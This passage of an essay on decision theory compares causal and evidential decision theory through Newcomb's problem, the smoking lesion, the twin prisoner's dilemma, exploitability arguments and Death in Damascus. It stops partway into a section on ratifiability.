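# Alternatives to Causal and Evidential Decision Theory: Whether They Do Better and Whether AI Agents Need Them

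## The two standard theories and the problems that predictors pose

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In causal decision theory (CDT), one of the two standard accounts, the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. In the other, evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The two rules usually pick the same act, but they differ when someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. About fifty years of argument over such cases have produced many proposed replacements for both theories. The cases began as thought experiments, but they seem less remote for software, since an engineer can copy a program, read it, and run it beforehand to see what it will choose.

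### Acts, states and expected utility

Buchak's *Decision Theory* introduces the basic vocabulary with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook making an omelet is deciding whether to add a sixth egg, which may be rotten. Adding the egg is an act. The egg's being good or rotten is a state, meaning a way the world may be that the act does not cause. The act and the state together determine the outcome. Adding a good egg makes a six-egg omelet, and adding a rotten one ruins the omelet.

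A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. It need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that each additional dollar brings less satisfaction than the last, which would explain why a sensible person might take a sure $100 over a coin flip between $50 and $150. This rarely affects the answer to a predictor problem, so philosophers usually treat one dollar as one unit of utility.

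An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by a probability. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility. CDT and EDT differ in which probability they use.

A student's bad argument shows why that matters. The student reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether they pass or fail, so they shouldn't study. Schwarz assigns numbers to this case in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Passing has utility 1 after studying and 5 without it, while failing has utility −8 after studying and −2 without it. The chance of passing is 0.9 for a student who studies and 0.2 for one who doesn't. Studying then has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has expected utility 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

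Everyone accepts that answer, but there are two ways to explain the mistake. Perhaps the student forgot that studying is *evidence* of passing. Or perhaps the student forgot that studying *helps to bring about* passing. Each explanation goes with a formula. Write P(S | A) for the probability of state S on the supposition that the agent does act A, and u(A, S) for the utility of doing A in state S:

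**EDT:** value of A = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …

**CDT:** value of A = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + …

EDT weights each outcome by the probability of the state *given the act*, and CDT weights it by the probability of the state *regardless of the act*. The CDT formula works only if the act can't affect the states. The student therefore can't use "I will pass" as a state, because studying affects it, and needs states such as "I would pass either way", "I would pass only if I studied" and "I would fail either way". If skipping studying never causes anyone to pass, those three states have probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the CDT formula gives 0.1 and −0.6 again.

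EDT in this form goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work. Stalnaker first gave the causal formula in a private letter in 1972, published in 1980 as *Letter to David Lewis*. He proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would be the case", which equals P(S) when the act has no influence on S. Against EDT, he wrote that an act may be a sign of something good without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal into a full theory in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several later versions, which agree in ordinary cases.

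### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the case that divides the two theories. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published the case in 1969.

The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1 million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

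| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent considers the probability that the box is full given each choice, which is 99% for one-boxing and 1% for two-boxing.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*. One-boxing is worth more whenever *p* is greater than 0.5005, which is only 0.05 percentage points better than a coin flip.

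A CDT agent assigns some probability *q* to the box being full and uses the same *q* for both acts, because neither act affects the box.

- One-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever *q* is. A CDT agent who is 99% sure that the opaque box is full expects $991,000 from taking both boxes and $990,000 from taking only the opaque one. If the agent is instead 99% sure that it is empty, the figures are $11,000 and $10,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case.

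The same conclusion follows without probabilities. As the columns of the table show, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whether the box is full or empty. An act *dominates* its rivals if it does better in every state, and choosing a dominated act looks like a plain mistake.

But the student who wouldn't study also had a dominance argument, so we need a way to tell good dominance arguments from bad ones. A natural proposal is that they work only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this condition, since the box is much more likely to be full if you one-box. We can also redraw the table with "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as its columns, and assume that these are independent of the act. Neither act then dominates, because one-boxing pays $999,000 more than two-boxing if the predictor is right and $1,001,000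 less if it is wrong.

Nozick considered and rejected this solution in 1969, and repeated his reasons in Gardner's magazine column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. He thought the test should be whether the acts *influence* the states. The student's argument fails because studying influences passing, but the two-boxer's argument stands because taking a box doesn't influence what is in it. The redrawn table doesn't help the one-boxer, because the agent's choice does influence whether the predictor is right.

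Two-boxers have another argument, and I think it is the harder one to shake off.

Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to end up with as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice without having to ask, but an EDT agent takes only the opaque box. Schwarz adds that EDT awkwardly implies that the agent should pay the predictor £100,000, if offered the chance, to keep the contents secret. This is because an agent who sees inside the opaque box will take both boxes whatever it holds, and a good predictor will have foreseen that.

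Some people who would otherwise take both boxes feel that a perfect predictor changes the problem, since the only possible results are then $1 million for one box and $1,000 for two. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that a one-boxer who collects the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both. Much of the dispute is about whether that "would have" makes sense. Buchak separates two readings of "if I were to take both boxes, the opaque box would be empty". On a *backtracking* reading, one reasons from the imagined choice back to the prediction that must have preceded it, and the sentence is very probably true. On a causal reading, which CDT uses, one holds the past fixed and varies only the choice, so the sentence is exactly as probable as the box already being empty.

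### The smoking lesion

Many people would settle for EDT if Newcomb's problem were the only test. The standard objection to EDT uses medical cases. In Nozick's early version, a man would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, but he may have inherited a gene that causes both scholarly leanings and a fatal disease. EDT seems to tell him to take up baseball, because that would give him better evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career cannot change whether he inherited the gene.

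Later writers mostly use an example about smoking, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with the same stakes as Newcomb's problem. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, while 1% of people without the lesion get the same cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1 million. The agent can't tell whether they have the lesion. Schwarz notes that tobacco companies promoted a story of this kind in the 1950s to explain away the real link between smoking and cancer.

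Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers get cancer, the rates in Schwarz's example. An EDT agent values smoking at $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $201,000 and abstaining at 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, so it abstains. It would abstain whenever smoking raised the probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A CDT agent uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, so it values smoking $1,000 more and smokes.

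Most people side with CDT here, because abstaining gives up a pleasure and only spares the agent evidence of having the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already notices the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. But the case as stated keeps the correlation, so EDT recommends abstaining, which is the answer few people want.

Two-boxers say that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the smoking case, because something outside the agent's control determines whether it gets the million, and the agent's choice determines whether it gets the thousand. Nozick warned that whatever makes one case clear and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who relies on the parallel needs to explain why Newcomb's problem seems less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference is that the predictor works from a model of the agent's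 reasoning and the lesion doesn't. Even a CDT agent treats the two cases differently if it can commit itself early enough. It would bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would see no point in binding itself to abstain from smoking.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two separated players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Now let the other player be a psychological twin, who reasons in the same way and will almost certainly reach the same decision. These are the agent's payoffs in Yudkowsky and Soares's version:

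| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs and the reasoning are the same as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent with a perfect twin expects $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting, so it cooperates. A CDT agent reasons that it cannot influence a twin in another room and that defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does, so it defects. Two CDT agents therefore get $1,000 each.

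In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the resemblance between the two problems is complete. In Newcomb's problem, an agent gets the million if and only if a predictive process indicates that the agent will leave the thousand. The best predictive process would be to make a replica of the agent, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. The replica could be flesh and blood, or "a pattern of bits in a computer". Another person in the same situation is also a replica, though not a very exact one. If that person takes the replica's place, the result is a prisoner's dilemma.

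The twin case shows that the timing of the prediction doesn't matter. The twin may choose before the agent, at the same moment or afterwards, as long as neither choice affects the other. The two-boxer's argument therefore can't rest simply on the past being fixed. The prediction doesn't need to be very accurate either. Lewis arrives at the same threshold of 50.05%, and remarks that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". In Schwarz's example, a prisoner is 80% confident that a like-minded partner will make the same choice. A prisoner who confesses gets five years if the partner also confesses and none if the partner stays silent. A prisoner who stays silent gets eight years if the partner confesses and one if the partner is also silent. On EDT's weighting, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence. An EDT agent therefore stays silent, whereas a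 CDT agent confesses.

Lewis defected and took both boxes, however good the replica.

### Why the split persists

Nozick wrote in 1969 that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which answer is right. When *Scientific American* ran the puzzle in 1973, 89 of the first 148 readers to write in favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Most of the rest thought the set-up impossible, and five proposed to cheat. The letter writers were not a fair sample, but the reasons they gave are useful. Many one-boxers mistook the dominance argument for an attempt to outsmart the predictor. Nozick pointed out that the two-boxer expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best.

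So the two sides agree on the facts, and even on the likely winnings. Stalnaker, for example, says that an agent who has just taken both boxes should bet on the opaque one being empty. The two sides disagree about what those winnings show. One-boxers argue that a rule for getting money has failed if it predictably gets less of it (the "why aren't you rich?" argument). Two-boxers reply that this compares people who faced boxes with different contents. The economist William Bamberger, one of the magazine's readers, objected that the one-boxer works out the average payoff of people who choose one box, when the question was what each choice would pay a given individual.

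Different attitudes to risk do not explain the split between one-boxers and two-boxers. The political scientist William Riker suggested something close to this explanation, that the two camps simply have different utility curves for money. Nozick replied that a one-boxer and a two-boxer need not differ in how they choose among ordinary gambles. The formulas support him. If the extra $1,000 mattered a tenth as much as the million, Lewis's threshold for the predictor's accuracy would rise from 50.05% to 55%, but the argument would be the same. With a perfect predictor, the EDT agent compares a certain million with a certain thousand, which involves no risk, and two-boxers still take both boxes. In the causal comparison, taking both boxes pays more in every state, so anyone who prefers more money to less will do it, whatever their attitude to risk. Theories that let an agent give extra weight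 to the worst outcomes may well improve on expected utility for insurance or investment, but their users must still choose between P(S | A) and P(S), which is where EDT and CDT disagree.

Many people would like to one-box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Neither standard theory allows this combination, because a CDT agent smokes but takes both boxes, and an EDT agent takes one box but abstains from smoking. Gibbard and Harper held that no rational agent could consistently do both. Much of the work on alternatives is an attempt to prove them wrong.

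## What it means for one decision theory to do better than another

Anyone who proposes a replacement for CDT and EDT claims that it does better, but people mean different things by that. Most philosophers want to know which choice is rational for an agent in a given situation. An engineer may care more about which kind of agent is best to build. Someone forecasting how future AI systems will behave wants to know which kinds of agent will arise, given how developers train them and which ones stay in use.

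The answers can differ even for one person thinking about one problem. Suppose a two-boxer is writing a program that will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. Tonight the predictor will read the program, forecast its choice with 99% accuracy and fill the opaque box accordingly. A program that takes only the opaque box has an expected payoff of $990,000, and one that takes both boxes has an expected payoff of $11,000. The choice of program affects the prediction, so CDT recommends writing the one-boxing program, even if it costs $900,000 more. But if the same programmer personally faces boxes that the predictor filled yesterday, CDT recommends taking both.

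A two-boxer can consistently write a one-boxing program, because writing a program and taking a box are separate acts with different effects. So the higher earnings of one-boxing programs don't by themselves show that a two-boxer has chosen wrongly. One-boxers and two-boxers also don't always agree about which program to write. If the predictor filled the box yesterday after forecasting which program the programmer would write, CDT recommends writing a two-boxing program.

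Selection may produce agents that nobody would have chosen on principle. A firm that keeps whichever trading program earned most last year is selecting for money, even if nobody there has a view about rationality. If the programs rarely meet predictors, one-boxers and two-boxers will earn about the same and both will survive. But if rival traders learn to profit by predicting the programs, the firm will drop those that lose money.

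### Average wealth

According to the "why aren't you rich?" argument, one theory does better than another if its followers end up richer on average. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up much richer on average than two-boxers.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops this reply with a variant in which an observer leaves the million for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box, and green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue becomes far richer, but only because Blue gets better opportunities. Blue gives up $1,000 every time, while Green could not have done better. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to detect a neural property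 that one-boxers tend to have, and argues that this property is like having blue eyes.

One-boxers can object that the comparison assumes what two-boxers need to prove. An agent who knows their own eye colour learns nothing about the box from their choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes in the blue-eyes case. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about the box, and the two sides disagree about whether that evidence should affect the decision.

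Lewis called the argument a standoff. He had tried to show that *any* kind of rationality could leave people poor, so that one-boxers could no longer treat their own riches as proof. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. But this story contradicts itself, because once the agent expects a million to accompany a choice, that choice is the best available news, and EDT counts it as rational.

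Wells gets round this difficulty by using two choices in a row. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or, absurdly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which the agent will do and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if the box holds the bill and the forecast was "pay". In the other two cases a second coin sets it. Before choosing, the agent may look at the light, or may spend $2,000 to avoid looking. With a perfect predictor, these are the values that EDT assigns after a look:

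| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An EDT agent who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever the light shows, and will lose $2,000 on average. The agent foresees this, so it spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determined the box's contents, so neither agent had better opportunities than the other.

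Ahmed (2020) replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that the example is really four possible decision problems, and that EDT followers do at least as well as CDT followers in each. According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Ahmed objects partly that the two agents start with different evidence, because each knows which theory it will follow later. Weatherson answers that this objection would also rule out the comparison in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer who knows their own habits expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one.

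Another example from Weatherson avoids the complaint. The player sees a coin land and announces "up" or "down", and then a demon who has predicted the player's strategy guesses how the coin fell. After heads, any sensible player announces "up". After tails, EDT recommends "down", which reveals how the coin fell but pays 44. The EDT player gets 40 after heads, so the average is 42. A causal theory proposed by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow recommends "up" both times. The demon then has to guess at random, and the player gets 400 whenever the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong, which raises the average to 127.

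If we cut the prize from 400 to 50, the causal player averages 39.5 and the EDT player is ahead again. Neither player's choices change, because the prize is available only after heads and their theories disagree only after tails. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the wealth argument. I would conclude, slightly more cautiously, that a higher average in one problem is weak evidence for a theory unless we have a particular reason to care about that problem. Some causalists look for a better measure. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer decides that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much the agent has.

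### Success-first theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that EDT's winnings in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate it, because the success doesn't generalise. If the opaque box is replaced with a transparent one, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, so an accurate predictor leaves that box empty and both kinds of agent get only $1,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 even when it can see the million does well in both versions. Greene calls theories that aim at this broader success "success-first".

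Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who varies one thing and measures how the outcome changes. In Newcomb's problem, we could vary either the agent's act or the agent's decision theory. If we vary the act and hold the box's contents fixed, two-boxing adds $1,000. If we vary the theory early enough for the predictor to respond, agents whose theories recommend one-boxing get about $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks someone can care only about causes and still favour one-boxing. A success-first agent can also smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which is the answer most people want, because changing an agent's theory doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory allows an agent to both one-box and smoke.

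These thought experiments need some controls. Greene gives the agents accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, and excludes problems that reward or punish agents for the theory they use. Greene also excludes predictions made before the agent could have adopted any theory, such as before the agent was born. Such cases test what Greene calls the "agent generator" rather than the agent's rationality, although an engineer may need to test the agent generator.

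Greene argues that the success of a theory settles which act is rational, because it would be odd if being rational made an agent do worse once we have removed differences in ability, belief and luck. This argument has some force, but a two-boxer can accept every result of the second experiment, having already agreed to write the one-boxing program. Greene needs the further premise that an act is rational because the best theory to have recommends it. If the boxes are glass, that premise implies that the agent should leave $1,000 in plain view for no further benefit. In a harsher case, known as Bomb, it can imply that the agent should take a box that visibly holds a bomb.

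### Exploitability

Two-boxers can explain away missing out on $1 million more easily than losing money on a deal they chose to accept. In Newcomb's problem they still get $1,000, and a two-boxer who expects the opaque box to be empty would never pay more than that to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, therefore designed an offer that a CDT agent accepts and loses money on, although it could have refused at no cost.

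A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. A box the buyer buys contains money only if the seller was wrong, so the expected net gain from buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT uses this figure, so it recommends buying nothing.

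CDT uses the buyer's probabilities for what is already in the boxes. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1, a purchase of box 2 and no purchase, respectively. These add up to 1.

- Probability that box 1 holds money: *p*₀ + *p*₂
- Probability that box 2 holds money: *p*₀ + *p*₁

The two probabilities sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the CDT agent buys it, but loses 25 cents on average. Once the agent has paid, it believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

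The seller only needs to predict better than chance, as long as she adjusts the prize. If she is right 55% of the time and sets the prize at $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice to turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the offer is due on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel it. A CDT buyer knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday and can't bind itself on Monday to refuse. It therefore treats the purchase as a future event with an expected value of −$0.25, and pays the $0.20 to avoid it. It could have kept its money by refusing on both days. The loss results from how CDT chooses on Tuesday, since an EDT agent who expected to switch to CDT overnight would also pay on Monday.

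Causalists have several replies, some much better than others. One is that nobody could predict a buyer who was trying to be unpredictable. But if the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict its choice by running it. Letting the buyer toss a coin doesn't fully solve the problem, because CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box. The seller could also empty the boxes whenever she sees the buyer randomise.

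A second reply, which applies only to the Monday version and not to the single offer, is that CDT and EDT both often judge an act differently at different times. For example, an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before seeing into two glass boxes, but would take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this but point out that the agent learns something between the two judgements in the glass-box case, whereas nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday.

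In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option is rational only if it has the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs *at the time of choice*. An agent about to buy box 1 believes that box 2 probably has the money, so it can't rationally buy box 1, and the same goes for box 2. Nor can it rationally refuse, because an agent about to refuse believes that both boxes are probably full. It should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent. If she can foresee it, Schwarz is inclined to prefer refusing, though he could also understand the view that the norms of rationality don't apply here, so that no option is permitted or forbidden.

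That answers the charge that CDT *endorses* a losing purchase. It is less helpful to someone designing a program that the seller can read, because the program has to do something and CDT may not specify what. Causalists could also change how the agent handles its uncertainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an agent that considers several probability assignments and judges each option by the assignment that is worst for it. This agent refuses to buy either box, since each might well be empty, and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the offer is strong evidence against orthodox CDT, but it doesn't require anyone to accept one-boxing.

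Schwarz finds a case of Gallow's more puzzling. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put $0 in the box it predicts the agent will end up with, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the remaining one. Whatever the prediction about swapping, the next box holds $100 more than the one the agent picked, so CDT recommends paying. With a perfect predictor, a CDT agent always ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even. Indecision doesn't help here. Schwarz falls back on the reply to the wealth argument, pointing out that the predictor puts −$100 in a CDT agent's first box and $0 in an EDT agent's.

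### A measure for a whole population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers call one theory better than another without defining "better". To define it, the paper scores each decision theory *d* by E(U(*d*)), the average utility that would result if a policy-maker used education or regulation to make everyone in a population follow *d*.

Sjölander computes the score with a structural equation model, in which each variable has an equation that determines it from its causes and some random factors. To represent the policy, one deletes the equation for "the theory this agent follows", sets that variable to *d* for everyone, and recalculates whatever depends on it. If the agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to, CDT scores at least as well as EDT. (Sjölander's own rule, which has each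 agent maximise its individual utility and not a population average, scores best of all.)

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because an agent's theory can also affect the prediction. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. The score is then

E(U(*d*)) = *x* × P(agent takes both boxes) + *z* × P(predictor forecasts one-boxing).

Suppose that moving everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast by Δ. CDT gains *x* from the extra box and loses Δ × *z* from the less favourable forecasts, so it scores higher only if Δ < *x*/*z*. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, Δ would have to be below 0.001.

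How the predictor works now matters as well as how often it is right. If it reads the agent's theory and is 99% accurate whichever theory the policy-maker imposes, then Δ is 0.98 and EDT scores $979,000 more. If it uses only age, sex and education, then Δ is zero and imposing EDT would cost everyone $1,000, however accurate the predictions were before the policy. EDT's recommendation depends only on the correlation between choices and predictions, so its followers could keep one-boxing in a population where it gained them nothing.

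A theory that randomises may beat both EDT and CDT. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for anyone whose chance of two-boxing is below 50%. Agents whose theory has them take both boxes 49% of the time would then get $1,000,490 on average, compared with $1,000,000 under EDT and $1,000 under CDT.

The measure makes claims about "doing better" precise enough to check. But the policy-maker, like the programmer, intervenes on the theory before the prediction, so the measure is a guide to which agents to create. A two-boxer can therefore accept all the arithmetic and still take both boxes. The scores also depend on the prizes and the predictor's method, so they rank theories for only one specified problem at a time.

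### Whether any theory can win everywhere

No decision theory comes out ahead in every problem, but some problems obviously shouldn't count in the comparison. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence that CDT is more rational. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem unfair if it rewards agents for their decision procedure, but fair if it rewards them for their predicted actions. Newcomb's problem is fair by that standard, even though two-boxers do worse in it.

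*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows that excluding the unfair problems is harder than it looks. Its counterexample can be constructed for any decision theory X. An agent may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this.

If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, so followers of a theory that requires taking the transparent box do at least as well as X's followers and sometimes better. Whatever X is, followers of some other theory can do better. Amending X to handle this problem produces a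 new theory, which has a problem of its own.

The set-up names a theory, but it doesn't reward or punish anyone for *following* that theory. All agents find the same boxes with the same contents, and their payoffs depend only on which box they take. Nobody has to predict the agent, so the two-boxer's complaint about unequal opportunities doesn't apply. Greene's exclusion doesn't clearly apply either, since it covers rewards that depend on the theory the agent actually uses. (Greene did suspect that no theory is best in every acceptable experiment.)

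Skalse considers two responses. The first is that followers of different theories face different problems, because agents who know their own theory can predict their own choices and so have different beliefs from followers of other theories. That would also disqualify many comparisons between one-boxers and two-boxers. The second is that a follower of X is right to take the $1,000, because if X recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing. But then the rational choice seems to depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse doubts that this is really different from saying that the agents face different problems.

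A designer can accommodate this result by giving more weight to the problems they think an agent is likely to meet. Exploitability also remains a usable standard. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a problem aimed at a particular theory can always leave its followers with less than someone else, but that this provides no general way to make them *lose* money when they could have declined to take part. For example, a follower of X who takes the transparent box still gains $1,000.

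## Causal theories revised to give stable advice

CDT values an act using the agent's current probabilities for the states. When the agent's choice is evidence about the states, those probabilities change as the agent makes up its mind, and CDT's advice is unstable if it then recommends a different act. The advice never changes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more at every probability. But it does change in many cases where no act dominates the rest, including Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer of two boxes at $1 each. Several philosophers have tried to revise CDT to remove this instability while still recommending two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

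### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took the standard example from literature. A man knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight and will live only if he misses it. He can go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, has already forecast which city the man will choose and will wait for him there. In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski (2022) assigns survival a value of 1,000 and death a value of 0.

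| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Man in Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 |
| Man in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

If the man expects to be in Aleppo, he thinks Death is probably there too, so CDT recommends Damascus. Once he is about to leave for Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo. EDT rates the two cities equally, since he should expect to meet Death in whichever one he chooses.

People object to CDT's advice here for two reasons. One is that a permission seems worthless if it lapses as soon as anyone uses it, as Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. The other is that CDT turns the man's beliefs about his own choice into reasons for choosing. Suppose he lives in Aleppo and knows that he is lazy, so he will probably stay at home. CDT then treats his laziness as a reason to travel to Damascus, although he can prove the forecast of his own behaviour wrong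 simply by setting out. Some philosophers, such as Isaac Levi, deny that people can assign probabilities to their own acts while they are still deliberating. If they are right, CDT may have no advice to give the man at all. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, replies that people can have such probabilities even if we can't measure them with bets in the usual way. (A bet on your own choice may change what you choose.)

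The man in Damascus is in such a bad position that a causalist can dismiss the case as a tie. Andy Egan's 2007 counterexamples are harder to dismiss because one option in each looks clearly better.

### The psychopath button

You would like all psychopaths dead, and you can press a button that kills them all. But you might be a psychopath yourself, and you care much more about staying alive. Pressing is worth +10 if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are, and refraining is worth 0. You believe hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. The chance that you are one is 95% given that you press and 5% given that you refrain.

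Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so CDT uses the same probability *p* of being one for both acts. Pressing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*, so CDT recommends it whenever *p* is below 10%. Now let *c* be your credence (your degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that you will press. Then

*p* = 0.95*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*) = 0.05 + 0.9*c*,

and pressing is worth 5 − 90*c*. If you are sure that you will refrain, pressing is worth +5 and CDT recommends it. If you are sure that you will press, pressing is worth −85 and CDT recommends refraining. So CDT recommends pressing only to people who don't expect to press.

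Many people think you should leave the button alone, as EDT also recommends, but not everyone accepts the case as a counterexample to CDT. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Schwarz thinks CDT gets the case right, for a reason discussed below.

It helps to have some notation before looking at the repairs. Let V(B | A) be the expected value of doing B, for someone who has just learned that they will do A:

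V(B | A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(B, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(B, S₂) + …

The values for the button are as follows.

| | Given that you will press | Given that you will refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of pressing | −85 | +5 |
| Value of refraining | 0 | 0 |

For Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, they are:

| | Given one-boxing | Given two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one-boxing | $990,000 | $10,000 |
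| Value of two-boxing | $991,000 | $11,000 |

EDT evaluates each act on the assumption that the agent performs it, so it compares −85 with 0 and $990,000 with $11,000. The causal repairs compare acts within a column, using the same beliefs about the states for both acts. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 in both Newcomb columns, so a theory that uses only these comparisons recommends taking both boxes.

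### Ratifiability

The oldest repair came from an evidentialist. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Richard Jeffrey that the evidential theory he had founded sometimes picked the wrong act. Jeffrey proposed that an agent should make only *ratifiable* decisions. An act A is ratifiable if

V(A | A) ≥ V(B | A) for every alternative B.

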